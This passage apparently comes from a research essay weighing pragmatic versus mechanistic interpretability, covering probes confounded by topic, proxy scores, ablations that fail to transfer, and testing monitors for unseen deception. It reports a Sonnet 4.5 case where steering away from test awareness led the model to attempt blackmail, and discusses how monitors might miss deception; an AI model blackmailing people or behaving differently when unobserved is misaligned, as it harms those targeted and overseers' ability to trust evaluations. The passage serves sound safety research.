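Joshi and colleagues give a similar example about text. If every change in sentiment in a collection of texts comes with a change in topic, nobody can separate the two from those texts alone. A probe meant to detect sentiment might then detect topic instead, in which case it would fail on reviews of an unfamiliar kind of product. They add that researchers who first establish what the evidence can identify may need fewer experiments to find out where a method works.

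Nanda and colleagues' essay already contains much of the pragmatists' answer. They warn that researchers who try too hard to improve a proxy score may end up fitting the quirks of the test, and they advise researchers to keep asking how the proxy could differ from the real goal and what happens on a different distribution. When the proxy stops tracking the goal, researchers should change it, but they can do so only if they notice, and the essay gives less guidance on how to notice than on how to choose a proxy.

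In the Sonnet 4.5 example, Nanda and colleagues report that several steering directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not lead it to attempt blackmail as the chosen direction did. Those directions may have removed only the words and left the model's recognition of the test in place. Or the chosen direction may also have encouraged bad behaviour, the kind of side effect that Nanda and colleagues acknowledge is difficult to rule out. Whether 8% is a good estimate of how the model would behave outside a test depends on which explanation is right.

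A pragmatist can point out that causal evidence doesn't guarantee transfer either. In the bracket networks, the effect of an ablation on familiar strings poorly predicted its effect on new ones. Replacing a probe with an intervention therefore won't by itself solve the problem of transfer. This is compatible with the position of Joshi and colleagues, who ask for causal claims to come with limits too.

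For detectors, researchers can often rule out a rival explanation without changing any activations. They could distinguish the detector that reads h1 from the one that reads h2 with a few hundred abusive requests that don't mention the demographic group, and harmless ones that do. Joshi and colleagues are right that researchers have to think of the rival explanation before they can collect such examples. Once they have the examples, though, they can measure the detector's reliability directly without knowing its mechanism, as the pragmatists argue.

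The dispute is hardest to settle for behaviour that nobody can sample in advance, such as a new form of deception in a more capable model. Developers can't measure a monitor's accuracy on cases that don't exist yet, so they need another reason to expect it to work. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a known mechanism can provide that reason, but their best method requires an algorithm for the task, which is much harder to write down for deception than for comparing prices. Without such an algorithm, developers can test a monitor on many models and kinds of deception, and check whether it still works on those they left out when building it.
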